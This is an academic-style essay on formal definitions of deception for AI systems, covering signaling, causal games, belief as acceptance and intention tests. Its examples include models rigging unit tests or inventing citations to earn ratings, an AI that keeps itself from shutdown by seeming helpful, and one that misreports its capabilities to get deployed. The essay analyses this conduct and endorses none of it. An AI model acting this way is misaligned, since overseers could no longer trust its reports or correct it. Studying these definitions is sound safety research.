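The November 2025 survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, by Boyuan Chen and colleagues, also starts from animal signaling. Chen and colleagues say that their definition applies regardless of whether the system has anything like mental states. A signaler sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and then acts. The signal is deceptive if:

- the action gives the signaler an actual or potential gain in utility;
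- the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, on some model of decision-making that may allow for limited rationality; and
- the receiver's belief is objectively misaligned with the signaler's belief, though it may not be false.

The definition in Chen and colleagues' survey refers to the beliefs of both the receiver and the signaler, but not to intention. Searcy and Nowicki required a response that would be appropriate if Y meant X, and they compared X with the world. Chen and colleagues instead require a response that is rational given what the receiver believes, and they compare the receiver's belief with the signaler's.

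Strangely, the survey's definition does not require the receiver's belief to be false. Suppose an airline's booking assistant has a record of twelve empty seats on a flight but tells a customer that only one is left, and she buys it at once. Unknown to the assistant, a tour group has just taken the other eleven, so her belief is true. If we treat the record as the assistant's belief and the sale as its gain, the message is deceptive under the survey's definition. It is not deceptive under the traditional or biological definition, because there was only one seat left.

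If the record wrongly shows one seat when there are twelve, each definition gives the opposite result. The assistant reports what its record shows, the customer forms a false belief, and the assistant makes a sale. This is deception under the biological definition because the assistant benefited from the error, but not under the survey's definition, because the assistant and the customer hold the same belief. Comparing the two parties' beliefs therefore partly replaces the lack-of-belief clause in the traditional definition, since it excludes honest mistakes that benefit the sender.

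But a true belief is a strange result for a successful deception, and the first booking message looks more like a failed attempt. Chen and colleagues apply this part of their definition inconsistently. Elsewhere they write that deception induces false beliefs, and when they extend the definition to a series of messages, they compare the receiver's beliefs with the truth.

The comparison also requires more of the deceiver than the lack-of-belief clause, which a system with no beliefs satisfies automatically. Read literally, the survey's definition requires the signaler to have a belief, so it would exclude the fireflies, and also Olivia's emails if Olivia has no beliefs.

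Chen and colleagues probably use "belief" in a looser sense than the everyday one, though their survey does not explain it. They allow the receiver to be an evaluation system, and they count it as deceptive when a model modifies unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) so that its code passes. A unit test does not believe anything in the everyday sense. If passing the code is enough for a test to "believe" that the code works, then people could have such "beliefs" even if eliminativism is true.

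### When a made-up citation becomes deception

A language model may invent a citation simply because it has no access to the real literature. Chen and colleagues call this hallucination, not deception, even if the citation happens to impress the user and earn the model a good rating. They would call it deception if the model produced false citations consistently in a way that exploited their effect on users. To tell these apart without inferring intent, they propose three observable marks, all of which must be present:

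- **Adaptivity:** the signal becomes more likely as its utility to the signaler increases.
- **Reproducibility:** the signal recurs in similar contexts and strengthens over time.
- **Causal impact:** the signal significantly affects what the receiver believes and does, and through that the signaler's utility.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot about sleep and memory, and it cites a paper that does not exist to support its answer. She likes the answer and rates it highly, and the developer uses her rating in training. We can learn almost nothing from this exchange alone about whether the marks of deception are present.

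Researchers could test for causal impact by showing some users the answer with the citation and others the same answer without it. If 70 percent approve of the first version and only 50 percent approve of the second, the citation is affecting their ratings. But a harmless hallucination could also pass this test, since users may like citations regardless of how the model produced them.

An ordinary error can also easily meet the reproducibility requirement. A model that has learned a wrong reference from its training data may repeat it every time someone asks about sleep. Requiring repetition helps exclude a citation that appears only once, but a citation that became more frequent over successive rounds of training would be more suspicious.

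Whether this counts as deception therefore depends mostly on adaptivity. Researchers could compare how often the model invents papers for users who reward citations and for users who check them. If it does so in 8 percent of answers to both groups, the student's citation was probably a lucky accident. If the rates are 15 percent and 1 percent respectively, and the questions are otherwise similar, the model is inventing papers more often for users who reward citations. With the other two marks also present, Chen and colleagues would treat this as deception, whether or not the model has anything like a plan.

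They use the same approach to separate deception from what some philosophers call "bullshit", speech produced with indifference to the truth. Any benefit from bullshit is supposed to be incidental. But if training on ratings has made a model invent citations more often for users who like them, the model could be indifferent to the truth and still show all three marks.

The marks describe a pattern of outputs, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether the student's citation was deceptive until they have looked at many others. Causal impact includes an effect on belief, but the experiment with and without the citation measures only approval. Users might have liked the longer answer without believing the paper was real. In a better experiment, researchers would tell some users beforehand that the paper does not exist. If the citation no longer raised those users' approval, that would be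 good evidence that its effect depended on users believing the paper was real.

### What "appropriate if Y meant X" assumes

Chen and colleagues explicitly include the receiver's beliefs in their definition. The biological definition doesn't mention beliefs, but it might still require us to interpret the receiver when we decide what Y means and which responses are appropriate.

Searcy and Nowicki infer a signal's meaning from what it correlates with and how receivers respond. An alarm call means that a predator is present because animals usually call when one is, and because those that hear the call flee, which would benefit them if there were a predator. Correlation alone is not enough to determine meaning. In the firefly example where every hunter answers, the flash occurs with a mate 75 percent of the time, but with "a mate or a hunter" every time. If the flash meant "a mate or a hunter",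 it would always be true and no hunter would deceive anyone. A post titled *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* raises the same problem for words. If someone says "dog" for a dog four times in five and for a tree the rest of the time, the word might mean *dog* and sometimes be false, or it might mean *probably a dog*.

We can choose between these meanings by considering what benefits the receiver. Flying towards the flash helps a male reproduce if a mate is there and gets him eaten if a hunter is there, so his response is appropriate when a mate is present. We can establish this by counting offspring, without knowing what he thinks. The evidence may be incomplete, since a female frog who prefers deep croaks might be choosing a large mate or an old one. Searcy and Nowicki propose measuring which of the two benefits her.

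Fitness is not a sensible standard for most human responses. If the email meant that Mack could pay on November 30, planning to do so was appropriate because she wanted to keep her apartment. Gene left his umbrella at home after a forecast of rain because he enjoys singing in the rain. If we did not know this, we could conclude that the forecast meant sunshine to him. Interpreting responses this way requires attributing desires to people, and an eliminativist who rejects beliefs may reject desires for the same reasons.

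We could avoid this by choosing an external standard, such as money, health or points in a game. In an experiment with fixed payoffs, a response is appropriate to X if it earns the most when X is true. That works well in the laboratory, but outside it someone has to decide which payoffs matter to the person, and the obvious way is to find out what she wants.

We could also take the meaning of Y from the public language, since Mack's email was in ordinary English. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* points out that David Lewis, whose signaling games Skyrms builds on, explained linguistic conventions by assuming rational agents who have thoughts. Skyrms showed that simple signaling systems can arise without that assumption, either through evolution or through trial-and-error learning, in which players repeat actions that were rewarded. If this explanation extends to English, we could say what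 the email meant without attributing beliefs to anyone. We would still need a standard for whether Mack's response was appropriate.

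## Belief defined by how an agent responds

Researchers who model a situation as a game set their own standard for appropriate responses by specifying what each party gains from every outcome. Some have also used these models to define an agent's beliefs by what it does and would do, regardless of its internal processes.

They work with *structural causal games*, which Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*.

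### Variables, policies and agents

A structural causal game consists of variables and arrows that show which variables directly affect others. *Chance variables* stand for facts that no agent in the game chooses, *decision variables* for the agents' choices, and *utility variables* for how well each agent does. An arrow into a decision variable is called an *information link* and means that the agent can observe the variable the arrow comes from before choosing. In Hammond and colleagues' job-market example, an automated hiring system can observe whether an applicant went to university but not whether she is hard-working, so an arrow runs to the hiring decision from her education but not from her temperament.

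Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give a simpler example in *Discovering Agents*. A mouse in the middle of a row of three squares chooses whether to go left or right. Because of some ice, it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's choice is a decision variable, its final position is a chance variable, and its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left.

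The game itself doesn't specify what the mouse will choose. That depends on the mouse's *policy*, which is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it can observe. Once every agent has a policy, we can calculate how likely each outcome is and how well each agent does on average.

In a *structural* model, all the randomness comes from background variables, such as whether the mouse slips this time. A *setting* gives each of these variables a value. A setting and a policy for every agent together determine everything that happens. We can therefore ask what an agent would have done in the same setting if one thing had been different, and the definition of belief relies on such questions.

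Kenton and colleagues define an *agent* as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If someone moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, a mouse that was aware of the change would start going left. This awareness can be modest, since the mouse could gain it through repeated trials.

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat on its own is not an agent either. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in cold weather. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat counts as an agent when we include the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Retraining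 would adapt the policy to a changed environment, but the finished policy does not adapt on its own.

### The war game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) use this notion of an agent in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* because their definition of belief also depends on how a system would adapt. Their main example is a game between a signaler and a target. The signaler is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaler knows which it is. The signaler defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack.

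The signaler gets 2 if the target does not attack. It gets a further 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. Its total payoffs are therefore:

| Signaler's type | Defend, no attack | Defend, attack | Retreat, no attack | Retreat, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The target gets 1 if it attacks a weak signaler or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

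To predict how the two will play, Sahbane and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. They propose one in which the signaler always defends and the target attacks only if the signaler retreats.

We can check this from the payoffs. Against such a target, a strong signaler gets 3 by defending and 0 by retreating. A weak signaler gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it should also defend, even though defending does not suit it. Always defending gives the signaler an average payoff of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, compared with 2.8 if it honestly retreated whenever it was weak.

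The target always sees the signaler defend, so it learns nothing about the signaler's type. Its average payoff is 0.9 if it leaves the signaler alone and 0.1 if it attacks. Its plan to attack if the signaler retreats doesn't lower its payoff, because the signaler never retreats. Neither side can gain by changing its policy, so this is an equilibrium.

The game has another equilibrium, in which the signaler always retreats and the target attacks only if the signaler defends. A strong signaler then gets 2 by retreating and 1 by defending, while a weak one gets 3 by retreating and 0 by defending. But this equilibrium depends on the target attacking a signaler that unexpectedly defends, which would be an odd response. A weak signaler already gets its highest possible payoff by retreating, so only a strong one could gain by defending. A target that worked this out would not attack, and strong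 signalers would then defend. The equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues analyze holds up under the same reasoning, because only a weak signaler could gain by unexpectedly retreating.

### Belief as acceptance

The definition of belief comes from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt. The wording here follows two papers that restate it, Sahbane and colleagues' and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, by Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026). An agent believes a proposition φ if:

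1. it acts as though it had observed that φ is true; and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

The agent's belief is false if φ is false in the given setting. Starace and colleagues say the definition replaces belief, a mental state, with *acceptance*, which is behavioral.

Suppose that the signaler in the war game is weak, and let φ be the proposition that it is strong. We can work out whether the target accepts φ as follows:

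1. The signaler defends, and the target leaves it alone.
2. If the target had observed that the signaler was strong, it would have left it alone, since this would earn 1 and attacking would earn 0. The target therefore acts as though it had observed that φ is true.
3. If the target had observed that the signaler was weak, it would have attacked, for the same reason. It would therefore have acted differently on observing that φ is false.
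4. The target meets both conditions, so it accepts that the signaler is strong. The signaler is in fact weak, so the target has a false belief.

This argument does not mention the target's confidence. The target can know that the signaler always defends and that one signaler in ten is weak, and so have a credence of 0.9 that this one is strong. That was also the probability before the signaler acted. The weak signaler's bluff does not raise the target's confidence, but it deprives the target of the evidence that an honest retreat would have provided.

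### What follows from the definition

Starace and colleagues list several consequences of the definition, which are easy to derive once we name three actions. Let *a* be what the agent actually does, *a*₁ what it would do on observing that φ is true, and *a*₀ what it would do on observing that φ is false. The agent accepts φ if *a* = *a*₁ and *a*₁ ≠ *a*₀. It accepts that φ is false if *a* = *a*₀ and *a*₁ ≠ *a*₀.

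It follows that no agent accepts both a proposition and its negation, because its action would then have to be the same as both *a*₁ and *a*₀, which differ. People sometimes seem to hold contradictory beliefs, but under this definition they cannot do so in a single decision.

An agent also cannot have a false belief about something it observes, because an information link gives it the true value. If φ is false and the agent observes this, it does *a*₀, but to accept φ it would have to do *a*₁, which must differ from *a*₀. People do sometimes misread what they see. To represent someone who misreads a date, we would need one variable for the date on the page and another for what she takes it to be, with an information link only from the second.

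If *a*₁ and *a*₀ are the same, the agent's behavior does not show whether it believes φ, and Starace and colleagues call its belief *unidentifiable*. For example, the signaler in the war game defends whether it is strong or weak, so we cannot identify any belief about its strength from its behavior, even though it observes its own type directly. If it switched to the honest policy of retreating when weak, it would have an identifiable and true belief about its strength.

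With more than two options, *a* may also differ from both *a*₁ and *a*₀. The agent then responds to whether φ is true but accepts neither φ nor its negation, which is a natural way to represent someone who is undecided.

### What the modeler supplies

To apply this definition, a modeler has to choose which variables to include in a model. A proposition here is a statement about the values of those variables, such as "the signaler is strong and it does not retreat", so an agent can have beliefs only about what the modeler has included.

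Mack believed that a person in the leasing office was writing to her. A model of her case might have variables for the message, her decision to stay in the apartment and the date of the eviction, but it could not express the proposition that a person wrote the message without a variable for the author. If we added that variable, but Mack would have stayed even if she had known that an AI system was writing, her belief about the author would be unidentifiable, although she told a news station what it was. The model could also include her decision whether to phone the office for confirmation. If she did not phone, but would have done so on learning that the author was a machine, then she accepted that it was a person. Whether the definition attributes this belief to Mack therefore depends on which decisions the model includes, even when nothing about her differs.

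The list of options matters in a similar way. Suppose the target in the war game can also post guards without attacking, which earns it 0.95 whether the signaler is strong or weak. When the signaler defends, posting guards is now better than leaving the signaler alone, which earns 0.9 on average. But a target that observed the signaler's strength would still leave it alone, and one that observed its weakness would still attack, because each of these earns 1. The target's choice matches neither, so by this definition it no longer accepts that the signaler is strong, even though its credence is still 0.9 and the signaler is still bluffing.

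This is not necessarily a defect. A target that posts guards is hedging, and it seems reasonable to say that it has not simply taken the signaler to be strong. But it means that we must decide which of an agent's possible actions to distinguish before we can find out what the agent accepts. If we count posting guards as one way of not attacking, the definition again implies that the target believes the signaler is strong.

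Kenton and colleagues criticize researchers for often assuming a causal model without much justification. They propose using experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are utilities. A researcher might change how often the ice makes the mouse slip, or where the cheese usually is, and see whether the mouse's policy changes. Such experiments can show that a proposed model has the wrong arrows or wrongly treats something as an agent. But the researcher must already have chosen the variables and know how to measure and change them, so the experiments cannot determine which propositions are worth including.

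### Acting "as though it had observed"

In the war game, the target sees only whether the signaler defends or retreats, so its policy does not include a response to seeing the signaler's type. We have to specify that response to apply the definition of acceptance.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli show one way to do this in an earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022). They note that models of this kind do not represent beliefs explicitly, so we can reason about beliefs only through their influence on behavior. To find out whether the signaler's behavior keeps the target from acting on the truth, they add an information link to the game so that the target can observe the relevant variable. They then let the target choose its best policy in the new game while the signaler keeps its old one. In the war game, if we add a link from the signaler's type to the target's decision,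 the target attacks when it sees that the signaler is weak and does not attack when it sees that the signaler is strong, which matches the answers used above.

The target's responses may depend on which agents can adapt to a change in the game. Hammond and colleagues distinguish changes that agents can take into account when choosing their policies from changes made after they have chosen. Here, the new link is added after the signaler chooses but before the target does. If the signaler could adapt as well, it would retreat when weak, because the target would attack it either way and retreating would at least earn 1. The target's responses would be the same in this game, but they might differ in a more complicated one.

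The calculation also assumes that the target chooses its best option, but sometimes two options are equally good. In Ward and colleagues' main example, a human decides whether to shut down an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned with her preferences or not. She gets 1 for shutting down an unaligned system or leaving an aligned one running, and −1 for a mistake. The system cares mostly about staying on, so it helps humans whether it is aligned or not. Its helpfulness therefore gives her no information, so her credence that it is aligned stays at 0.5 and both of her options earn 0 on average. In the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues describe, she never shuts the system down, so by the definition of acceptance she believes that it is aligned. If she had broken the tie the other way, the definition would imply that she believed the opposite on the same evidence.

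Instead of calculating what an agent would do, we could run an experiment. Starace and colleagues say that we can test an algorithm's beliefs by changing its inputs and checking whether its behavior changes. This is straightforward for a simple program with an input for the signaler's type. With a human target, we would have to provide evidence that she found as convincing as seeing for herself. If the signaler were weak, we would also have to mislead her, because we could find out what she would do on "observing" strength only by giving her a false report.

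Language models present a further difficulty. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), changing the context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. If a tester adds a sentence to the prompt saying that the signaler is weak, and the model attacks, it may be responding as it would to a real observation, or it may be continuing a story in which the signaler is weak. Both explanations predict the same output in the test, but they could predict different outputs when the model acts on its own observations.

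### Stalnaker's account of belief

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker also explained belief in terms of action. On his account, beliefs dispose us to do what would satisfy our desires if those beliefs were true. Park and colleagues apply this kind of dispositional account to AI systems.

In the war game, this account and acceptance give the same result. The target wants to attack a weak signaler and leave a strong one alone. Not attacking would satisfy that desire if the signaler were strong, so by not attacking, the target acts as if it believed the signaler was strong.

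The definition of acceptance seems to have an advantage over Stalnaker's account because it does not refer to desires, and the same action can be evidence of different beliefs in agents with different desires. For example, a target that wanted to fight only strong opponents would leave the signaler alone if it believed the signaler was *weak*. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) therefore models an agent's goals together with its beliefs, and assumes that the agent's actions would lead efficiently to its goal if its beliefs were true.

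The chivalrous target would attack if it observed strength and hold back if it observed weakness, so the definition of acceptance correctly counts its restraint as accepting that the signaler was weak. If we can observe how the target responds to each piece of information, we do not need to know what it wants. But if we have to calculate its responses, as Ward and colleagues do, we need its utilities, which play the same role as desires in Stalnaker's account.

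The accounts can disagree when a belief makes no difference to a particular decision. Gene, who enjoys singing in the rain, leaves his umbrella at home when it rains and presumably when it is sunny too. If the umbrella is the only decision in the model, we cannot identify any belief he has about the weather, even when he is quite sure that it will rain. On Stalnaker's account, a belief is a disposition that can affect many decisions, so Gene's belief might show in his decision to go outside and sing. A modeler could get the same answer by adding that decision to the model, but only if she thought to include it.

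Acceptance also ignores reasoning that does not lead to a different action. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) suggests that a believer is disposed both to reason and to act in ways consistent with the proposition, as a first attempt at a definition that covers both humans and AI systems. Someone who privately draws conclusions from a rumor but does nothing about it might believe the rumor by this standard, though her belief is unidentifiable under the definition of acceptance.

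### Agents with different games in mind

In the war game, the target is uncertain about the signaler's type but knows everything else about the game, including the probabilities, the payoffs and, in equilibrium, the signaler's policy. Standard models of this kind assume that all the agents share correct prior beliefs about the game and about one another's beliefs. Most victims of deception do not have such accurate beliefs. If Mack's account is right, she did not know that some of the messages from her apartment complex might come from an AI system without authority to grant extensions.

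Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) relax this assumption in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*. (A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, is a game with the same three kinds of variable, but its arrows need not represent causes.) In their example, an AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports its capability level to a human, who decides whether to deploy it. The human can see the system's real capabilities and wants to deploy it only if its report is honest. But the system mistakenly thinks that the human cannot see its capabilities and that the human wants to deploy it only if they are low.

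The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. It would get 1 every time by telling the truth. But given its mistake, it makes sense for the system to always report low capabilities. The human then refuses to deploy it in the one case in ten where its capabilities are high, so its average payoff falls to 0.8.

Foxabbott and colleagues represent this by giving each agent a probability distribution over possible games. Each game includes its own account of the other agents' beliefs, so the model can also represent what the system thinks the human thinks. The usual notion of equilibrium works badly here because it allows the system to expect the human to act at random in the game the system imagines they are playing, even with no reason to think the human irrational. Foxabbott and colleagues replace it with a procedure for agents who consider one another's beliefs only to a limited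 depth. The procedure starts with an agent that takes everyone else's policy as fixed, finds that agent's best response, and works back up to the real game.

The system is wrong about which information links exist and what the human wants. The earlier definition fits this mistake awkwardly, because its propositions concern the values of variables. We could add a variable for whether the human can see the system's capabilities, and another for her preferences. The system would then accept that she cannot see its capabilities if it would have told the truth on observing that she can. Instead of inferring beliefs from behavior, Foxabbott and colleagues have the modeler assign them to each agent as probabilities, and behavior follows from these beliefs. They add that we can interpret even the "ground truth" game as the modeler's own beliefs about the situation.

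## Intention and the full definition in causal games

Acceptance gives researchers a behavioral substitute for belief. They also need a substitute for intention, because the traditional definition covers only false beliefs that the deceiver causes on purpose. For this, they ask what an agent would do if an outcome were certain to happen anyway.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If the insurer would pay him anyway, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the payment. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that the fire would do so.

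### The guarantee test

The test comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They begin with a simpler rule, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted if acting had made no difference to that outcome. This rule fails when an agent has two reasons to act and either would be enough alone. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and would have planted it to kill either one alone. He would still have planted it if it could not hurt Rufus, or if it could not hurt Sibella, so under the simpler rule he intended to kill neither.

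Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead fix the outcome at the value it has under the agent's actual choice, and then compare that choice with an alternative. If π is the agent's policy, π′ is an alternative and *O* is the outcome, the agent intends *O* when

*EU*(π) ≤ *EU*(π′, with *O* fixed as it is under π),

where *EU* is the agent's average utility. If it takes several outcomes together to make the alternative at least as good, the agent intends all of them, as long as none could be left out. Louis would not bother with the bomb if both deaths were certain, but he would if only one were, so he intended both.

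The result can depend on which alternative we use for comparison. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job pays the same and would please his parents. The money adds 5 to his utility, impressing his girlfriend adds 3, pleasing his parents adds 2, and working subtracts 1. The job he takes therefore has a utility of 7, compared with 6 for the other job and 0 for not working.

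Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Not working would be worth 5 if he were sure of the money, 3 if he were sure of impressing her, and 8 if he were sure of both. Only the last of these is at least 7. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because being sure of impressing her would raise the other job's value from 6 to 9.

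In the war game, the signaler always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaler retreats. Sahbane and colleagues compare the signaler's policy with the honest one of retreating when weak. The average payoffs are:

- 2.9 for always defending;
- 2.8 for the honest policy, because the target attacks whenever the signaler is weak; and
- 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0 for the honest policy if the target is certain not to attack.

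With that guarantee, honesty is better than always defending, so the signaler intends to avoid an attack. This conclusion again depends on the alternative policy used for comparison. Always retreating earns 0.1, and a guarantee against attack would raise this only to 2.1, because a strong signaler would still rather defend. Avoiding an attack is therefore not enough by itself to explain why the signaler chooses its policy over always retreating.

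Ward and colleagues refine the test to specify when an agent intends an outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had said that an agent intends only the best outcome it considers possible, which gives odd results when the best outcome depends on luck. For example, a recommender algorithm might show addictive videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the algorithm even more. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only while asleep, although it cannot influence when the user falls asleep.

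Ward and colleagues therefore apply the guarantee in as few settings as possible. In the war game, guaranteeing that the target will not attack a weak signaler is enough to raise the honest policy's expected utility to 3.0. Guaranteeing the same for a strong signaler leaves it at 2.8, because the target would not have attacked a strong signaler that defended. By this version of the test, the signaler intends to prevent an attack only when it is weak.

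### The three clauses

We can now state the full definition of deception, again relying on Sahbane and colleagues' restatement of *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. An agent *S* deceives an agent *T* about a proposition φ if:

1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision;
2. *T* believes φ, and φ is false; and
3. *S* does not believe φ.

Belief here means acceptance, and the three conditions correspond to the traditional definition's intention, false-belief and lack-of-belief clauses. In the war game, let φ be the proposition that the signaler is strong. When the signaler is weak, it intentionally causes the target not to attack, and the target falsely accepts φ. The signaler does not accept φ itself, because it would also have defended on observing that it was weak. It therefore deceives the target. When the signaler is strong, φ is true, so it does not deceive the target.

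The intention clause makes this definition narrower than the one in the 2022 paper by Ward and colleagues, which was based only on an agent's incentives to influence another agent. One of their examples is an AI system that predicts whether a diamond is in a vault and is rewarded only for accuracy. It gives its prediction in coordinates that are too precise for the human operator to understand, so she has to guess. Under the 2022 definition, the system has an incentive to deceive her, as a side effect of pursuing accuracy. Under the three-clause definition, it does not deceive her, because its reward does not depend on her decision, and it would have no reason to change its report if that decision were guaranteed.

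### Deception and indifference to the truth

The weak signaler meets the lack-of-belief clause in a strange way. Its belief about its own strength is unidentifiable, so it meets the clause by failing to respond to its type, and not by accepting that it is weak. (Sahbane and colleagues write that the signaler does not believe it is *weak*. This seems to be a slip for "strong", but under their definition both statements are true.)

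Starace and colleagues word the clause differently, requiring that the deceiver "does not operate as though φ is true". Read literally, this means the weak signaler would not count as deceptive, since it does exactly what it would do if it were strong. To classify it as deceptive, as intended, we have to count an agent as operating as though φ is true only if it would act differently on observing that φ is false.

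An agent that never had the relevant information can also meet the clause. In another example from the 2022 paper, an AI system in a nuclear command center can pass on or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. A human will launch missiles if she learns that an attack is coming. The system gets 1 if she does not launch and −1 if she does.

Suppose the probability of an attack is 0.2, so she will not launch without the report. Withholding the report earns the system 1, and passing it on earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If she were certain not to launch, passing it on would also earn 1, so the system intends to prevent a launch. When an attack is coming, she falsely accepts that there is none. The system does not accept this, because it would still withhold the report if it observed that an attack was coming. All three clauses are met, so the system deceives her even though it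 does not know whether an attack is coming.

Ward and colleagues had suggested that a definition based on honesty, meaning that an agent accurately signals its own observations, would exclude this case, but a clause that requires only a lack of belief does not.

The three-clause definition therefore blurs the line between deception and indifference to the truth. But it partly inherits this from the traditional definition, which we amended to cover Michael, who convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe without having any view about whether it is. If we count Michael as a deceiver, we should not object that the causal definition counts agents that neither know nor care what is true.

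More seriously, the definition does not distinguish the signaler, which observes the truth, from the system with the unread report. The guarantee test could separate them. If the target were certain not to attack, the signaler would start retreating when weak, which shows that it can use the information about its type. The system in the command center could not make its choice depend on the report's contents, whatever we guaranteed, because it has not observed them. A modeler who wanted to single out knowing deception could add a fourth condition requiring that the agent be able to make its choice depend on the truth.

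Starace and colleagues think willful ignorance and uncertainty are easier to handle in algorithms than in people, because the developer decides what an algorithm operates on. If she designs it to promote a proposition it does not encode as true, she has made an explicit choice. That seems right for a program written by hand, but it is less helpful for a language model, whose developers do not choose one by one which propositions it represents as true. Other researchers use evolutionary models to distinguish lies from bullshit. According to *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), these models help explain when each strategy is stable in a population.

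### Intending a decision or a belief

The traditional definition requires the deceiver to intentionally cause a false *belief*, whereas the causal definition requires it to intentionally cause a *decision*. This makes no difference in the war game because, when the signaler is weak, the target accepts that it is strong if and only if the target does not attack. Guaranteeing the decision therefore also guarantees the acceptance.

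But in other cases the difference matters. Suppose a shop's sales system offers a customer a discount on a repair plan for her phone. She buys the plan because she wrongly thinks the phone has no warranty. She would not have paid full price, and if she had known about the warranty, she would have refused the plan even at a discount. The system has no information about the warranty and offers everyone the same discount to sell more plans.

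The system deceives her according to the three clauses. It intentionally caused her to buy the plan, she falsely accepts that the phone has no warranty, and the system does not accept this. But she held this belief before the system acted, and the discount did not support it. The system profited from her mistake but did not cause it, so this is not deception under the traditional definition. The three-clause definition therefore seems too broad as stated, because it does not require any connection between the intended decision and the false belief.

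The 2022 paper contains a condition that could provide this connection. Under this condition, the deceiver would have no incentive to influence the target's decision if the target could observe the truth. The war game meets the condition because a target that could see the signaler's type would ignore whether the signaler defends. The discount would still influence customers who could see that their phones had no warranty, so the sales system would not meet the condition.

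A modeler could also add a variable for the target's belief, with arrows from the deceiver's signal to the belief and from the belief to the decision. The guarantee test, under which necessary steps towards a goal count as intended, would then apply to the belief directly. For example, Ward and colleagues say that a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them. Similarly, a weak signaler would not need to defend if the target were certain to believe it was strong.

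An agent's intentions can depend on which variables the model includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem, in which someone diverts a trolley onto a side track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches five others. If a single variable represents both the collision and the man's death, the person who diverted the trolley intended his death. If the collision and the death have separate variables, she intended the collision but not the death.

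The traditional definition requires the deceiver to intend the false belief, at least as a means to something else. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) follows this more closely than the three-clause definition does. It defines a deceptive policy as one that "knowingly installs false belief (and, in useful cases, behaviour)", and measures the victim's false beliefs before connecting them to what the victim does. This approach needs a model of the victim's beliefs, which researchers had avoided by defining belief as acceptance. A modeler who adds a belief variable also has to say what it represents.

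Starace and colleagues describe a system that influences decisions with only a poor model of beliefs. They built a character for a text-based role-playing game that gives players misleading advice, using a profile of each player inferred from the player's behavior. The profiles were 98 to 100 percent accurate about what players wanted but only 49 percent accurate about their belief systems. The character reverses the player's motivation and recommends actions that suit someone with different goals. About 96 percent of its successful deceptions used true statements and framing instead of outright falsehoods. The players were language-model agents and the effect on their behavior was modest, at 7.3 percentage points overall, so this is weak evidence about people.

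### The betting game

Sahbane and colleagues use a second game in which the deceiver can gain only by influencing the target. The correct answer is 0, 1 or 2, each with equal probability. The signaler sees the answer and reports a number to the target, which then bets on the answer. The target wants to bet correctly, and the signaler usually wants this too. But with probability 0.1, the signaler gains more if the target bets on the *next* number, with 0 coming after 2. Only the signaler knows when this happens.

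Sahbane and colleagues do not give exact payoffs, so suppose the signaler gets 1 when the target bets correctly and, in the rare case, 2 when the target bets on the next number. If the target trusts its reports, an honest signaler averages 1, and one that misreports in the rare case averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The target should still trust the reports because they are right nine times in ten, while a guess would be right only one time in three.

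Suppose the answer is 0 and the signaler misreports it as 1. The target bets on 1, as it would if it had seen that the answer was 1, so it has a false belief. The signaler intends this bet, because it would do just as well by reporting honestly if the target were certain to bet on 1 anyway. In the same circumstances, the signaler would have reported 2 if the answer had been 1. Its behavior therefore depends on the truth, and it accepts that the answer is *not* 1. Unlike the weak signaler in the war game, it would meet the stricter traditional wording, which requires the deceiver to believe that the claim is false.

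### Checking for deception and training against it

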